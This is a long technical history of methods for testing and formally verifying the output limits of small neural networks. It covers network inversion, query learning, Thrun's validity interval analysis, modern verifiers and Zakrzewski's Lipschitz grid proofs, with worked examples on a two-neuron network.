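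Linden (1992) gave a short history of this work in *Re: Network Inversion*, a message to an online discussion group. In experiments on handwritten digit recognition, the two researchers had looked for what they called minimal microfeatures. They had also found that inversion easily produced counterexamples very close to the boundary between two classes. A person could label each counterexample correctly and add it to the training set, and retraining would then move the boundary. Linden did not give error rates from before and after retraining.

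Linden and Kindermann noted that an inversion is not unique and depends on the starting point. DeMers (1992), replying to Linden's message, explained that if a network has more inputs than outputs, a surface of inputs normally produces the same output. For the robot-arm network, with six joint angles and one predicted coordinate, that surface would have five dimensions. There may also be several separate surfaces, and a gradient method stays on the one where it began.

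### The inversion tool in SNNS

Inversion soon became a standard function of the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS), a program for building and training networks. Mamier (1992) wrote the code and named the Kindermann/Linden method in its opening comment. *SNNS Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator User Manual, Version 4.2* (Zell, Mamier and colleagues) covers inversion first in its chapter on tools for analysing networks. According to its section *The Algorithm* (University of Stuttgart, 1995), the search starts from a uniform input pattern and ends when the output is within a chosen distance of the target.

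Users could also pull the search towards an input pattern of their choice. Mamier's code does this by adding a second term to each update, proportional to the difference between an input's chosen value and its current value. Setting all the chosen values to 0 switches off as many inputs as possible, so a user could look for the fewest active inputs with which a letter-reading network would still output "V".

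The manual's section on the *Inversion Display* describes the algorithm as "very unstable": one run may converge while another, with slightly different settings, continues indefinitely. In its sample run, the error was 0.4997 after 50 cycles and still 0.4990 after 250, but it had fallen to zero by cycle 269, so a user who stopped at cycle 250 would have wrongly concluded that the search had failed. The long plateau is consistent with an output neuron stuck at the wrong end of the logistic curve, where the slope is so small that each update barely changes the input.

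### A search on the small network

The small network, ν(x) = σ(x+1) − σ(x−1), must keep its output at or below 0.65 for every x from −2 to 2. To look for a violation, a tester can set the target to 0.7, start at x = 2 and use a step size of 10. The output there is 0.2215 and the slope of ν is −0.1514, so the first update is

x ← 2 + 10 · (0.7 − 0.2215) · (−0.1514) ≈ 1.28

| Step | x | Output |
|---|---|---|
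| 0 | 2.00 | 0.2215 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.3384 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.4207 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.4493 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.4581 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.4621 |

After about 15 steps, x is within 0.001 of 0. The slope at 0 is zero, so the search settles there with an output of 0.4621, well short of the target. The search has found no violation, but this does not prove that none exists, because it used only the outputs and slopes at the points it visited. Calculus shows that 0.4621 is this network's highest output.

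A different network could produce almost exactly the same search. Suppose the small network had two more hidden neurons:

ν(x) + 0.5·σ(100x − 140) − 0.5·σ(100x − 160)

The new neurons raise the output by about 0.5 between x = 1.4 and x = 1.6 and have almost no effect elsewhere. The output at x = 1.5 is now about 0.80, which breaks the limit. But the slope at x = 2 has hardly changed, so the first step still lands at x = 1.28, past this bump, and the search still ends at x = 0. Smaller steps from x = 2 would reach the bump, but small steps from x = 1 lead away from it, because the output rises towards x = 0. The output at x = 0 is now only a local maximum, higher than at nearby points but lower than at x = 1.5.

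In this case random tests would do better than the gradient. The bump covers 5 per cent of the domain, so there is less than a 1 per cent chance that 100 random inputs would all miss it. A tester can combine the two methods by starting many gradient searches from random points. When the network has many input variables, very few starting points may lead to a violation, so every search may still miss it.

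Finding an input that makes the network fail proves that the network violates its requirement. If the requirement is that outputs stay within a given range, the tester can identify a failure without knowing the correct output for that input.

### Unreadable images that a network accepted as digits

Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, wanted more control over which inputs a search would find. They fixed the desired output and then minimised or maximised another quantity, such as one input or the total darkness of part of an image. To solve this problem, they replaced the logistic curve with connected straight segments and used a modified form of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. For a network that read printed digits, each inversion took about 8 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds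 for gradient descent, and the solution was not guaranteed to be the best one.

Lu and colleagues tried the method on a network for reading handwritten digits from US postal codes. The network had 256 inputs, one per pixel, and 30 hidden neurons, and they trained it on 500 images. It correctly read 78.1 per cent of one test set and 82.9 per cent of another. They then computed 300 inversions for the outputs that the network gave to real digits, which took about 14 minutes each. The network classified all 300 resulting images as proper digits, though Lu and colleagues judged that a person could not recognise any of them as a digit.

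The two test sets, with 8,798 images in total, had not revealed this behaviour because they contained only real digits. The training set also contained only digits, so training had never required the network to reject anything else. Whether the fault is dangerous depends on how the network is used. Lu and colleagues gave the example of an equipment diagnosis system that might classify a faulty state as normal. The novelty detector that the Aston group recommended could have caught inputs so unlike the training data, but inversion let assessors find out whether a network needed one.

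### Query learning

Jenq-Neng Hwang, Jai Choi, Seho Oh and Robert Marks, at the University of Washington, used inversion to choose training data, a method they called query learning. Hwang, Atlas and Marks (1990), in *Neural Network Research at the University of Washington*, explained its appeal with the problem of finding an unknown point between 0 and 1 using an oracle that can tell whether any given number lies to the left or right of the point. An oracle is any source of correct answers, such as an expert or an expensive simulation. After N random queries, the remaining gap around the point is about 1/N. If each query instead halves the gap, it shrinks to about 1/2^N. After 20 queries, the gap is about a twentieth with random queries and about a millionth with halving.

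When a network has many inputs, the search has to locate a boundary instead of a single point. In *Classification boundaries and gradients of trained multilayer perceptrons*, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1990) considered a partly trained network with one output, which assigns an input to one class if the output is above 0.5 and to the other if it is below. They inverted the network with a target of 0.5 to find inputs on this boundary. At each one they calculated the gradient, which shows how steeply the output changes there, and used it to construct a pair of new inputs. The oracle classified these, and the network was then trained further on the results. Hwang, Choi and colleagues wanted the network to learn the boundary from far fewer examples than random selection would need.

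Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1991), in *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons*, applied the method to the security of electric power systems, where the network had to judge whether an operating state was safe. Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1997), in *Location of Operating Points on the Dynamic Security Border*, later studied the same kind of problem in detail, using a simulated system with 17 generators and a fault on one line. The network's 35 inputs were the total load and the real and reactive power from each generator. Its output was a stability score from 0 to 1, based on how long the fault could last before the system lost stability, with 0.5 marking the border between stable and unstable states.

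Jensen and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden neurons on 400 simulated states and tested it on another 100. The root mean square error was 0.10 and the largest error was 0.30. They then searched from each of the 100 test states for the nearest state on the border. The search converged in 94 cases, and they ran the full simulation on the states it found. By their criterion, which allowed an error of up to 50 per cent, the network misclassified 25.6 per cent of them.

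They added the misclassified states to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the process with 100 new test states. The proportion misclassified fell to 14.8, 13.0 and 12.3 per cent in the next three rounds, and they reported a final figure of about 1.3 per cent after four rounds. They did not explain the sudden final drop. The final figure also covers only states that the search reached, in one simulated system with one fault. In *Power System Security Boundary Enhancement Using Evolutionary-Based Query Learning* (1999), Jensen, El-Sharkawi and Marks later used an evolutionary search to spread the points more evenly along the border.

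### Ejection from a fighter jet

Choi later worked at Boeing, where query learning had a safety use. *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications* (Saad, Choi and colleagues, 2003) describes a network trained to predict whether a fighter pilot could eject safely. This depended on eight quantities, including altitude, speed and flight path angle. A simulator could calculate the answer, but it took about four seconds, which was too long in an emergency. Simulating every combination in advance on a reasonably fine grid would have taken about 35 years.

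In a simplified version with five inputs, adding queries to 3,300 random training examples improved test performance by 19 per cent on average. Using 73,712 random examples without queries improved it by only about 6 per cent. With all eight inputs, queries improved performance by 14 per cent on average.

A false "safe" is the more serious of the two possible mistakes, because a pilot who ejects after one may die. Saad and colleagues therefore generated 595 inputs by inversion and added only the 234 that the simulator classified as unsafe. This considerably reduced the number of false "safe" answers but increased the total number of errors.

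A second network controlled the thrust of an ejection seat's four rocket nozzles. Here the goal was to reduce the largest errors. Before any queries, the thrust of two nozzles was wrong by more than 500 pounds at 26 and 24 test points. One round of queries cut the number to 19 for each nozzle, and a second cut it to 18 and 17. About 70 per cent of these large errors therefore remained, so the method had improved the network without bringing its errors within a safe limit. (Pulina and Tacchella also retrained a network on counterexamples, which they obtained from a solver.)

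### The smallest change that alters a decision

Several of these researchers looked for an input close to a given one. In 1990 Kindermann and Linden extended their method so that the search minimised the error plus a penalty for distance from a chosen input. Lu and colleagues objected that the two goals conflict, because the penalty pulls the search away from an exact solution unless the chosen input already produces the target output. When they tried the method on a network with six inputs, it failed to converge even with a small penalty. Their own version required the exact output and minimised the distance subject to that condition. They applied it to randomly chosen reference points to trace a network's decision boundary and generate training data.

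Jensen and colleagues came closest to asking for the smallest change that alters a decision. They wanted their system to answer questions including "What is the nearest unstable operating point?" They explained that simple gradient descent might not find this point because the search can stop at a local minimum, the gradient may point away from the nearest part of the border, and a curved path can reach the border at the wrong place. They therefore started several searches around the current state and then slid each result along the border towards that state.

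But they were studying the power system. An operator needed to know which small change would make the real grid unstable, and the network was a fast substitute for the simulator. If the network and the simulator disagreed at the border between stable and unstable operation, the network needed more training. After 2013, researchers began using similar gradient methods to seek the smallest change that would make a network's answer wrong while the correct answer stayed the same. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor the earlier authors had looked for such changes.

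## Proving output limits with intervals and linear programming

Rule extraction produced a way to prove that a network has no bad inputs, which a search cannot do. Researchers in this field wanted to turn trained networks into if-then rules that people could read, so that a doctor, for example, could see why a network had diagnosed a disease before acting on the diagnosis. Most extracted rules only approximated the network, but researchers could prove that some held for the network on every input they covered. An output limit is a rule that needs this kind of proof.

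### Rules that approximate a network

Many early methods worked through a network one neuron at a time. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built a network from existing rules, trained it on examples and extracted the corrected rules. They assumed that every neuron was either fully on, with a response near 1, or fully off, with a response near 0. Their algorithm sorted a neuron's incoming weights into groups of similar size, replaced each weight with its group's average and dropped the groups that made no difference. The remaining groups became a rule such as "if at least three of B, C, D and not-E are true, then A".

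Averaging and dropping weights changes what the network computes. Towell and Shavlik accepted that their rules could miss cases the network recognised and include cases it rejected.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik analysed a network without using its weights. Their program, Trepan, had the network classify many inputs and used the results to grow a decision tree with at most 15 branching questions. On a set of heart disease records, the tree correctly classified 81.8 per cent of test patients, compared with 84.5 per cent for the network and 71.0 per cent for a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data.

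The tree and the network gave the same answer for 94.1 per cent of those patients. Researchers call this agreement fidelity, and it ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent across Trepan's four data sets. That may be enough for a doctor who wants a rough explanation. But the tree and the network disagreed about roughly one heart patient in 17, so proving that the tree never gives a dangerous answer would not prove the same of the network.

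### Validity interval analysis

In 1993 and 1994, Sebastian Thrun at the University of Bonn developed validity interval analysis, a way to prove rules about the network itself. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes the method, which assigns an interval to each input and neuron, then repeatedly removes values incompatible with the other intervals.

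The logistic function makes this difficult because its graph is curved. Thrun avoided the curve by working with its inverse,

σ⁻¹(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

which recovers a neuron's weighted sum from its response s. If the response of hidden neuron j must lie between p_j and q_j, its weighted sum must satisfy

σ⁻¹(p_j) ≤ a_j1·x_1 + … + a_jn·x_n + b_j ≤ σ⁻¹(q_j)

The two ends are now fixed numbers, and the expression between them is linear in the inputs. Linear programming can therefore find the smallest and largest values that any input or weighted sum can take while satisfying all such inequalities for that layer. The analysis has five steps:

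1. Give each input and neuron a starting interval. A hidden neuron about which nothing is known gets [0, 1], the full range of the logistic function.
2. Use the inverse logistic function to turn the intervals for a layer's responses into linear inequalities.
3. In the forward pass, find the smallest and largest possible weighted sum for each neuron, and apply the logistic function to get its new interval.
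4. In the backward pass, find the smallest and largest possible value of each input or earlier neuron that feeds the layer.
5. Repeat this for every layer until the intervals stop shrinking or a contradiction appears.

The analysis never widens an interval, and it never removes a value that the network could take within the starting intervals. If it reaches a contradiction, no input fits the starting intervals.

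Thrun used this to prove rules by contradiction. For example, the rule might be "if the input lies in this box, the output is above 0.5", where a box sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. To prove it, the analyst assumes the opposite, that some input in the box gives an output between 0 and 0.5, and runs the analysis. A contradiction proves the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking without a contradiction, the rule may be true or false, and the analysis does not provide an input that breaks it.

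### The proof on the small network

The output of the small network, ν(x) = σ(x+1) − σ(x−1), must stay between 0 and 0.65 for x from −2 to 2. The network applies no logistic function to this difference, so only the two hidden neurons need the inverse logistic function.

A single forward pass with intervals does not prove the output limits. As x runs from −2 to 2, σ(x+1) lies between 0.2689 and 0.9526, and σ(x−1) lies between 0.0474 and 0.7311. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives an output range of [−0.462, 0.905], which extends past both limits. The upper bound combines σ(x+1) at x = 2 with σ(x−1) at x = −2, and no single input can produce both values.

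To prove the upper limit, assume that the output is at least 0.65. Since σ(x−1) is never below 0.0474, σ(x+1) must be at least 0.65 + 0.0474 = 0.6974. The inverse logistic function turns this into x + 1 ≥ 0.835, so x ≥ −0.165. Similarly, σ(x+1) is never above 0.9526, so σ(x−1) can be at most 0.3026, which gives x ≤ 0.165. Any violation must therefore lie in this narrow strip around 0, and a second forward pass shows that the strip contains none:

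| Quantity | First forward pass | Backward pass, assuming output ≥ 0.65 | Second forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | [−2, 2] | [−0.165, 0.165] | [−0.165, 0.165] |
| σ(x+1) | [0.269, 0.953] | [0.697, 0.953] | [0.697, 0.762] |
| σ(x−1) | [0.047, 0.731] | [0.047, 0.303] | [0.238, 0.303] |
| Output | [−0.462, 0.905] | [0.65, 0.905] | [0.395, 0.525] |

The output cannot be both at least 0.65 and at most 0.525, so the network never exceeds its upper limit.

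For the lower limit, assume that the output is 0 or less. Then σ(x+1) is at most the highest value of σ(x−1), 0.7311, so x ≤ 0. Likewise, σ(x−1) is at least the lowest value of σ(x+1), 0.2689, so x ≥ 0. This leaves only x = 0, where the output is 0.462, which again contradicts the assumption. This completes the proof of the requirement without using the symmetry that the earlier calculus argument relied on.

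A computer has to round these numbers, and rounding in the wrong direction could exclude a real violation. To prevent this, a program can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the last example, that would leave a tiny interval around 0 instead of a single point, and the contradiction would still follow.

### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a Mitsubishi RV-M1 robot arm with five joints. From the joint angles, the network predicted the position of the arm's tip and the angle of its hand to the table on which the arm stood. A set of joint angles was SAFE if the tip stayed at or above the height of the table and UNSAFE if it would have to pass through it, a collision that would damage the robot. Thrun trained the network on 8,192 examples. It had five hidden neurons and four outputs. (Thrun also gives it four inputs, which does not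 match the five joints.)

To build a rule, Thrun chose a random set of joint angles that no earlier rule covered. A single point is a very small box, and the analysis easily confirms its class. The program then enlarged the box a little at a time, checking after each step that it could still prove the rule. From the starting angles 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, it reached this rule:

if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, then SAFE

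The starting box had ten bounds, two for each joint. The finished rule needed only two of them and covered 17.1 per cent of all possible joint positions.

Covering the rest was much harder. Thrun wrote that 11 rules were enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space. The published table of averages shows slower progress:

| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
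| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The two accounts of the early rules differ, but both show that the first few rules covered a large share and later ones added little.

These rules describe the network's predictions, and the arm itself may behave differently. Thrun called the network "considerably accurate" but gave no figure for its largest error. If the network places the tip too high, a rule can correctly state that the network predicts SAFE for joint angles that would drive the arm into the table. (The 2010 proof about a robot arm, by a SAT-based solver, also concerned a network's predictions.)

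### Why coverage stalls at the boundary

Each rule covers a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, and the whole box must lie on one side of the boundary between SAFE and UNSAFE. This boundary is curved, so only small boxes fit close to it.

A square cut along its diagonal shows how quickly the number of boxes grows. The largest box that fits in one of the two triangles covers half of it and leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape. A box in each of those covers half of what remains. Repeating this until 99 per cent of the original triangle is covered takes 127 boxes, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes 1,023. Halving the uncovered area takes about twice as many boxes with two inputs, but roughly 16 times as many with five, because the boundary then extends in four directions and the boxes have to be half as wide in each. Thrun noted that no finite number of rules would cover the whole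 space.

After 10,000 rules, 15.6 per cent of the joint positions still had no proof either way. Thrun found that the rules were most specific where the tip was close to the table, which is where an operator would most need a reliable answer.

In *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (1999), Maire carried unions of polyhedra backwards from the network's output to its input. Polyhedra have flat faces that can lie at any angle, so they can follow a slanted boundary better than boxes can. Maire reported that the method could make the rules as faithful to the network as desired. In a later paper on Thrun's method, *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (2000), Maire warned that proposing, refining and checking rules could take a great deal of computation.

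Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez used interval arithmetic instead of linear programming in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*. Their algorithm computed an output interval for a box of inputs in a single forward pass. It then moved the sides of the box by gradient descent, in an interval version of network inversion, until the whole output interval belonged to one class.

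They trained ten networks for each of four data sets. For one of the networks that classified liver disorders, 64 rules covered all 10,000 random points they used to measure coverage. On a standard artificial problem, an average of about 47,000 rules left 19 per cent of the points uncovered. The computation grew exponentially with the number of inputs, so they chose data sets with no more than six inputs.

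### True limits that the method cannot prove

Validity interval analysis is sound because it removes only values that the network cannot take, but it is not complete, because it handles each layer separately and so does not use the fact that all the neurons in a layer receive the same input.

The forgotten information made no difference on the small network. Even if the upper limit is 0.5 instead of 0.65, the analysis reaches a contradiction on the fourth backward pass. But now suppose that each hidden neuron is replaced by two identical copies with half the output weight:

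ν(x) = ½σ(x+1) + ½σ(x+1) − ½σ(x−1) − ½σ(x−1)

This network gives exactly the same output as before for every x, and its highest output is still 0.462. To look for a contradiction, assume again that the output is at least 0.5. In the backward pass, linear programming finds the lowest possible response of one copy of σ(x+1) by setting the other copy to its maximum and both copies of σ(x−1) to their minimum:

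2·0.5 + 2·0.0474 − 0.9526 ≈ 0.142

The forward pass had already shown that this response is at least 0.2689, so the new bound is useless. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.858 for each copy of σ(x−1), but the forward pass had already given a tighter one, 0.7311. No interval shrinks, and the analysis ends without proving or refuting the limit, even though the network satisfies it.

The calculation allows one copy to output 0.142 while the other outputs 0.9526, although both compute the same function of x. Exact copies are unlikely in a trained network, but neurons that respond similarly cause the same loss of precision to a lesser degree. Thrun acknowledged that treating layers independently made the analysis overcautious and could prevent it from confirming correct rules. A non-linear method that considered several layers together could prove more, but Thrun warned that an efficient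 one might also accept rules that the network did not obey.

Some loss is probably unavoidable for any fast method. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The proof converts any formula in a standard form of SAT into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment makes the formula true. Proving that the output always stays below 1 is then the same as proving the formula unsatisfiable, so a method that settled every rule quickly would also solve SAT quickly. Wurm also reported knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had made one about three decades earlier.

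### Interval propagation in current verifiers

Modern verifiers still use plain forward intervals, usually called interval bound propagation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main methods for bounding a network's output. Splitting the input domain and bounding each piece separately can give tighter bounds. On the small network, dividing [−2, 2] in half still gives an upper bound of 0.684, which is too high. With four equal pieces, forward intervals place every output between about 0.15 and 0.61, which proves the requirement without a backward pass.

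Thrun had described a similar procedure for finding rules. It started with very general rules, such as one that put every input in the same class, and split any rule it could not prove into rules for smaller boxes. The difficulty is that the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into four makes 4,096 boxes for a network with six inputs and about a trillion for one with 20.

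Agate, an early-stage verifier, combined interval bound propagation, input-domain splitting and a search for counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it last of 13 tools. This ranking is weak evidence against plain intervals, because a late bug had made Agate's counterexamples invalid.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, mainly relies on linear bounds, which preserve some of the information that intervals lose. Instead of two fixed numbers for each neuron, it calculates two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. On the small network, for x from −2 to 2, suitable lines are

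σ(x+1) ≤ 0.741 + 0.236x

σ(x−1) ≥ 0.259 + 0.236x

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and shows that the output is at most 0.482. Plain intervals give a limit of 0.905, and the true maximum is 0.462. Another pair of lines shows that the output is at least 0.221. One forward calculation proves both limits. It also works on the network with duplicated neurons, because identical neurons get identical lines.

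α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. The top tools in the competition also split the problem into cases, either by dividing the input domain or by branching on ReLU neurons. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, used linear bounds and a search for counterexamples but no splitting, and came ninth.

Linear bounds also lose precision if the verifier calculates them for one neuron at a time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that bounds covering several neurons together are tighter but take much longer to compute. It therefore proposes calculating joint bounds only for a small group of neurons whose individual bounds are likely to be too loose.

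The backward pass has a close modern counterpart in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which uses a linear bound on the output to cut away parts of the input box that are already proved safe. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 2, and the bound shows that a violation is possible only if x_1 + x_2 ≥ 3. Since x_2 is at most 2, x_1 must be at least 1, and the same argument applies to x_2. The verifier then needs to examine only a quarter of the original box. If nothing remains of the box, the proof is finished, as it was in one of Thrun's proofs when an interval became empty.

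Thrun had listed the amount of computation needed for repeated linear programming as a limitation of validity interval analysis. Zhou and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with simple formulas and a specialised procedure that runs on graphics processors. Their method completed a round of tightening in 0.0028 seconds, while a leading commercial solver took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations.

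On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, the more thorough version of the method cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. Running time fell less, from 115 seconds to 84. On a benchmark of networks used in databases and video streaming, the same version halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long, because the extra tightening took more time than it saved.

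CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich that came sixth in the competition, uses a method even closer to Thrun's proof by contradiction. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes how CORA calculates a region that contains all possible outputs, finds where it overlaps the unsafe outputs, and uses the overlap to shrink the input region without excluding any unsafe input. It then repeats the calculation on the smaller region. In one illustrated case, no overlap remained after the fourth round, which proved the network safe.

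## Proving output limits from a grid of test points

Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on aircraft fuel systems at Simmonds Precision Products in Vermont, proved output limits by running the network on single inputs, whereas interval methods pass whole boxes of inputs through it at once. Each test shows the output at only one point, but the network's weights limit how fast its output can change, so tests at closely spaced points can establish bounds for every input between them. Simmonds applied for a patent on the method in December 1999, and Zakrzewski published the first paper on it in 2001. Kurd and Kelly complained in 2003 of a "complete absence of analytical certification methods" for neural networks, although Zakrzewski's method had been in print for two years.

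Zakrzewski devised the method for fuel gauges. A gauge calculates how much fuel a tank holds from the height and tilt of the fuel's surface, which three coefficients can describe. Engineers traditionally stored this relationship in a look-up table, but tables become cumbersome as the number of inputs grows.

### The comparison with a look-up table

In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski blamed neural networks' reputation for unpredictable behaviour on a confusion between training and use. Training can be unpredictable, but a network with frozen weights is a formula with stored numbers, and someone can check it without knowing how the weights came about.

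A look-up table also consists of stored numbers and a formula, which calculates values between the entries as a weighted average of those at the corners of the surrounding cell. The aviation industry already understood and accepted such tables.

Zakrzewski found that the only difference that mattered for certification was the difficulty of finding a network's output limits. A table's output is a weighted average of its entries, so it always lies between the smallest and largest entry, but a network's limits cannot be read from its weights in this way. If a procedure could find limits on the network's output and on its difference from the table it replaced, the network should be no harder to certify than a table.

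The network would also be far smaller. A table with 20 entries along each of six inputs holds 64 million numbers, while a network with six inputs and 30 hidden neurons has 241 weights and biases.

This argument is strong when the network is frozen and there is a trusted table to compare it with. (Zakrzewski excluded networks that keep learning in flight.) Another advantage of a table is that engineers can trace each entry to a measurement or calculation and correct it without disturbing distant parts of the table, whereas changing one weight can alter a network's output throughout the domain. A proof that the network stays close to the table everywhere makes up for much of this, because engineers can then trace the table's entries instead.

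### From test points to limits

The procedure for finding a network's output limits has five steps:

1. Set a lowest and a highest value for each input, and divide each range into equal steps. This divides the domain into box-shaped cells.
2. Run the network at every corner of every cell.
3. Calculate a Lipschitz constant from the weights. This is a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K·d.
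4. For each cell, average the outputs at its corners, then add and subtract a margin that depends on K and the size of the cell.
5. Take the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound over all the cells.

(One formula in the patent takes the minimum for both bounds, but this is a misprint, since the patent's claims give the maximum for the upper one.)

For a network with one hidden layer of logistic neurons, a suitable constant is

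K = ¼ · [ |c_1|·√(a_11² + … + a_1n²) + … + |c_m|·√(a_m1² + … + a_mn²) ]

Each square root limits how fast one neuron's weighted sum can change as the input moves. The logistic function's slope is at most ¼, and the output weight c_j scales the result. Adding the neurons' contributions gives a limit for the whole network. (Lipschitz constants reappeared after 2013 in work on adversarial examples.)

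Zakrzewski gave several formulas for K and recommended using whichever produced the lowest value. One requires the eigenvalues of a matrix, and the authorities might have insisted on certifying the program that calculated them. Zakrzewski therefore included a cruder version that needs only elementary arithmetic. For a network with p hidden neurons, this version can overestimate the matrix's contribution to K by a factor of up to √p.

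The margin in step 4 is easiest to derive for a network with one input. Suppose a cell runs from a to b and has width Δ, and let f be the network's output. For any x in the cell, the output can have risen by at most K times the distance from either end:

f(x) ≤ f(a) + K·(x − a)

f(x) ≤ f(b) + K·(b − x)

The two distances always add up to Δ. Adding the inequalities and halving the result therefore gives

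f(x) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2 + KΔ/2

The same argument with falling outputs gives a lower bound of (f(a) + f(b))/2 − KΔ/2.

With n inputs, each cell has 2ⁿ corners. Each corner gives an inequality, and Zakrzewski averaged them all. The resulting margin is K·D, where D is the largest average distance from any point in the cell to its corners. With one input and grid spacing Δ, D is 0.5Δ. With six inputs and the same spacing along each, D is about 1.68Δ, so the same K gives a margin more than three times as wide.

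### The proof on the small network

The output of the small network, ν(x) = σ(x+1) − σ(x−1), must stay between 0 and 0.65 for x from −2 to 2. Its input and output weights are all 1 or −1, so K = ¼·(1 + 1) = 0.5.

With a spacing of 1, the test points are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The highest upper bound comes from the cells on either side of 0. In the cell from 0 to 1, the outputs at the ends are 0.4621 and 0.3808, so the bound is

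(0.4621 + 0.3808)/2 + 0.5·1/2 ≈ 0.6715

This is above 0.65, so the attempt fails. With a spacing of 0.5, the margin shrinks from 0.25 to 0.125. The highest upper bound is now

(0.4621 + 0.4400)/2 + 0.125 ≈ 0.5761

and the lowest lower bound, from the outermost cells, is

(0.3017 + 0.2215)/2 − 0.125 ≈ 0.1366

Nine evaluations of the network therefore prove the requirement.

The bounds are loose because K is about three times the network's steepest actual slope, 0.165. The formula adds the two neurons' slopes, although this network subtracts one from the other. It also assumes that both neurons can be steepest at the same point. Zakrzewski suggested calculating a separate K for each cell from the steepest slope each neuron can reach there. In the cell from 0 to 1, this reduces K to 0.447 and the upper bound to 0.6448, so the original five test points are just enough.

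The constant K makes the method sound. The earlier variant of the small network has a narrow bump near x = 1.5 that exceeds the upper limit. The five test points miss the bump, but the two neurons that produce it have input weights of 100, which raise K from 0.5 to 25.5. With a spacing of 1, the margin is 12.75, which is too large for the method to declare the network safe.

A finer grid can make the margin as small as the analyst likes. If the output stays strictly inside its limits, a fine enough grid will prove it, and if the output exceeds a limit, a fine enough grid will include an input that shows the violation. The procedure can run forever only if the output reaches a limit without exceeding it. Thrun's validity interval analysis, by contrast, could not prove an upper limit of 0.5 for the version of the small network with duplicated neurons, however long it ran. That version also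 has K = 0.5, and a grid of 33 points proves the limit.

### Tighter bounds from gradients

A bound based on K alone assumes that the output could rise at the maximum rate from every corner. Zakrzewski obtained much tighter bounds by calculating the gradient at each corner as well, along with a second Lipschitz constant, K′, that limits how fast the gradient can change. With one input, the upper bound becomes

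f(x) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2 + GΔ/2 + K′Δ²/4

G is the larger of the slopes at the two ends of the cell, each measured going into the cell. The last term accounts for changes in slope within the cell, and halving the spacing reduces it to a quarter.

For the small network, K′ is 0.192. Even with a spacing of 1, this method puts every output between 0.181 and 0.542:

| Method | Test points | Lower bound | Upper bound |
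|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5, spacing 1 | 5 | 0.051 | 0.672 |
| K = 0.5, spacing 0.5 | 9 | 0.137 | 0.576 |
| Separate K for each cell, spacing 1 | 5 | 0.124 | 0.645 |
| Gradients, spacing 1 | 5 | 0.181 | 0.542 |
| True range | – | 0.222 | 0.462 |

Zakrzewski used gradients mainly to bound the difference between a network and the table it was meant to replace. Suppose the small network replaces a table with entries 0.46 at x = 0 and 0.38 at x = 1. Between these points, the network is never more than about 0.020 above the table. A bound based on maximum growth rates adds the network's rate, 0.5, to the table's, 0.08, and allows an excess of up to 0.29, because it ignores that the network and the table fall together. The gradient method compares their slopes directly and reduces the bound to 0.090, or to 0.043 if each cell is half as wide. If the gauge had to be accurate to 0.05, an engineer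 could use the 0.043 bound but would have to reject the network if the only bound were 0.29.

### Noisy sensors and the simulator

A real gauge has to estimate the quantity of fuel from sensor readings, not from the exact position of the fuel's surface. The sensors may measure pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasonic pulses. These readings depend on one another, so the possible combinations do not fill a box that an analyst could divide into cells. Noise also makes it difficult to determine the best estimate for a given set of readings.

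In *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, Zakrzewski (2002) solved both problems by laying the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of the sensor readings. The state might consist of two attitude angles, the height and temperature of the fuel, and the size of the acceleration, all of which can vary independently. For each state on the grid, a simulator calculates the true fuel quantity and the readings that perfect sensors would give. The network estimates the quantity from those readings, and the analyst compares the estimate with the true value. To bound the error between grid points, the analyst also needs a Lipschitz constant for the simulator, because the readings change with the state. Zakrzewski presented this extension with commercial aircraft in mind.

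The analyst then assumes the worst possible noise. If the readings can be wrong by a total distance of at most z, the bounds widen by K·z on each side, and a finer grid does not reduce this widening. On the small network, an input error of up to 0.1 widens the bounds by 0.05, and the nine-point proof still succeeds. With an error of up to 0.4, no grid can prove the upper limit of 0.65, because the true maximum of 0.462 plus the widening of 0.2 exceeds it. Yet the network's output never exceeds 0.462 for any input. The method fails because it allows the noise to raise the output at the maximum rate even where the output is already at its peak.

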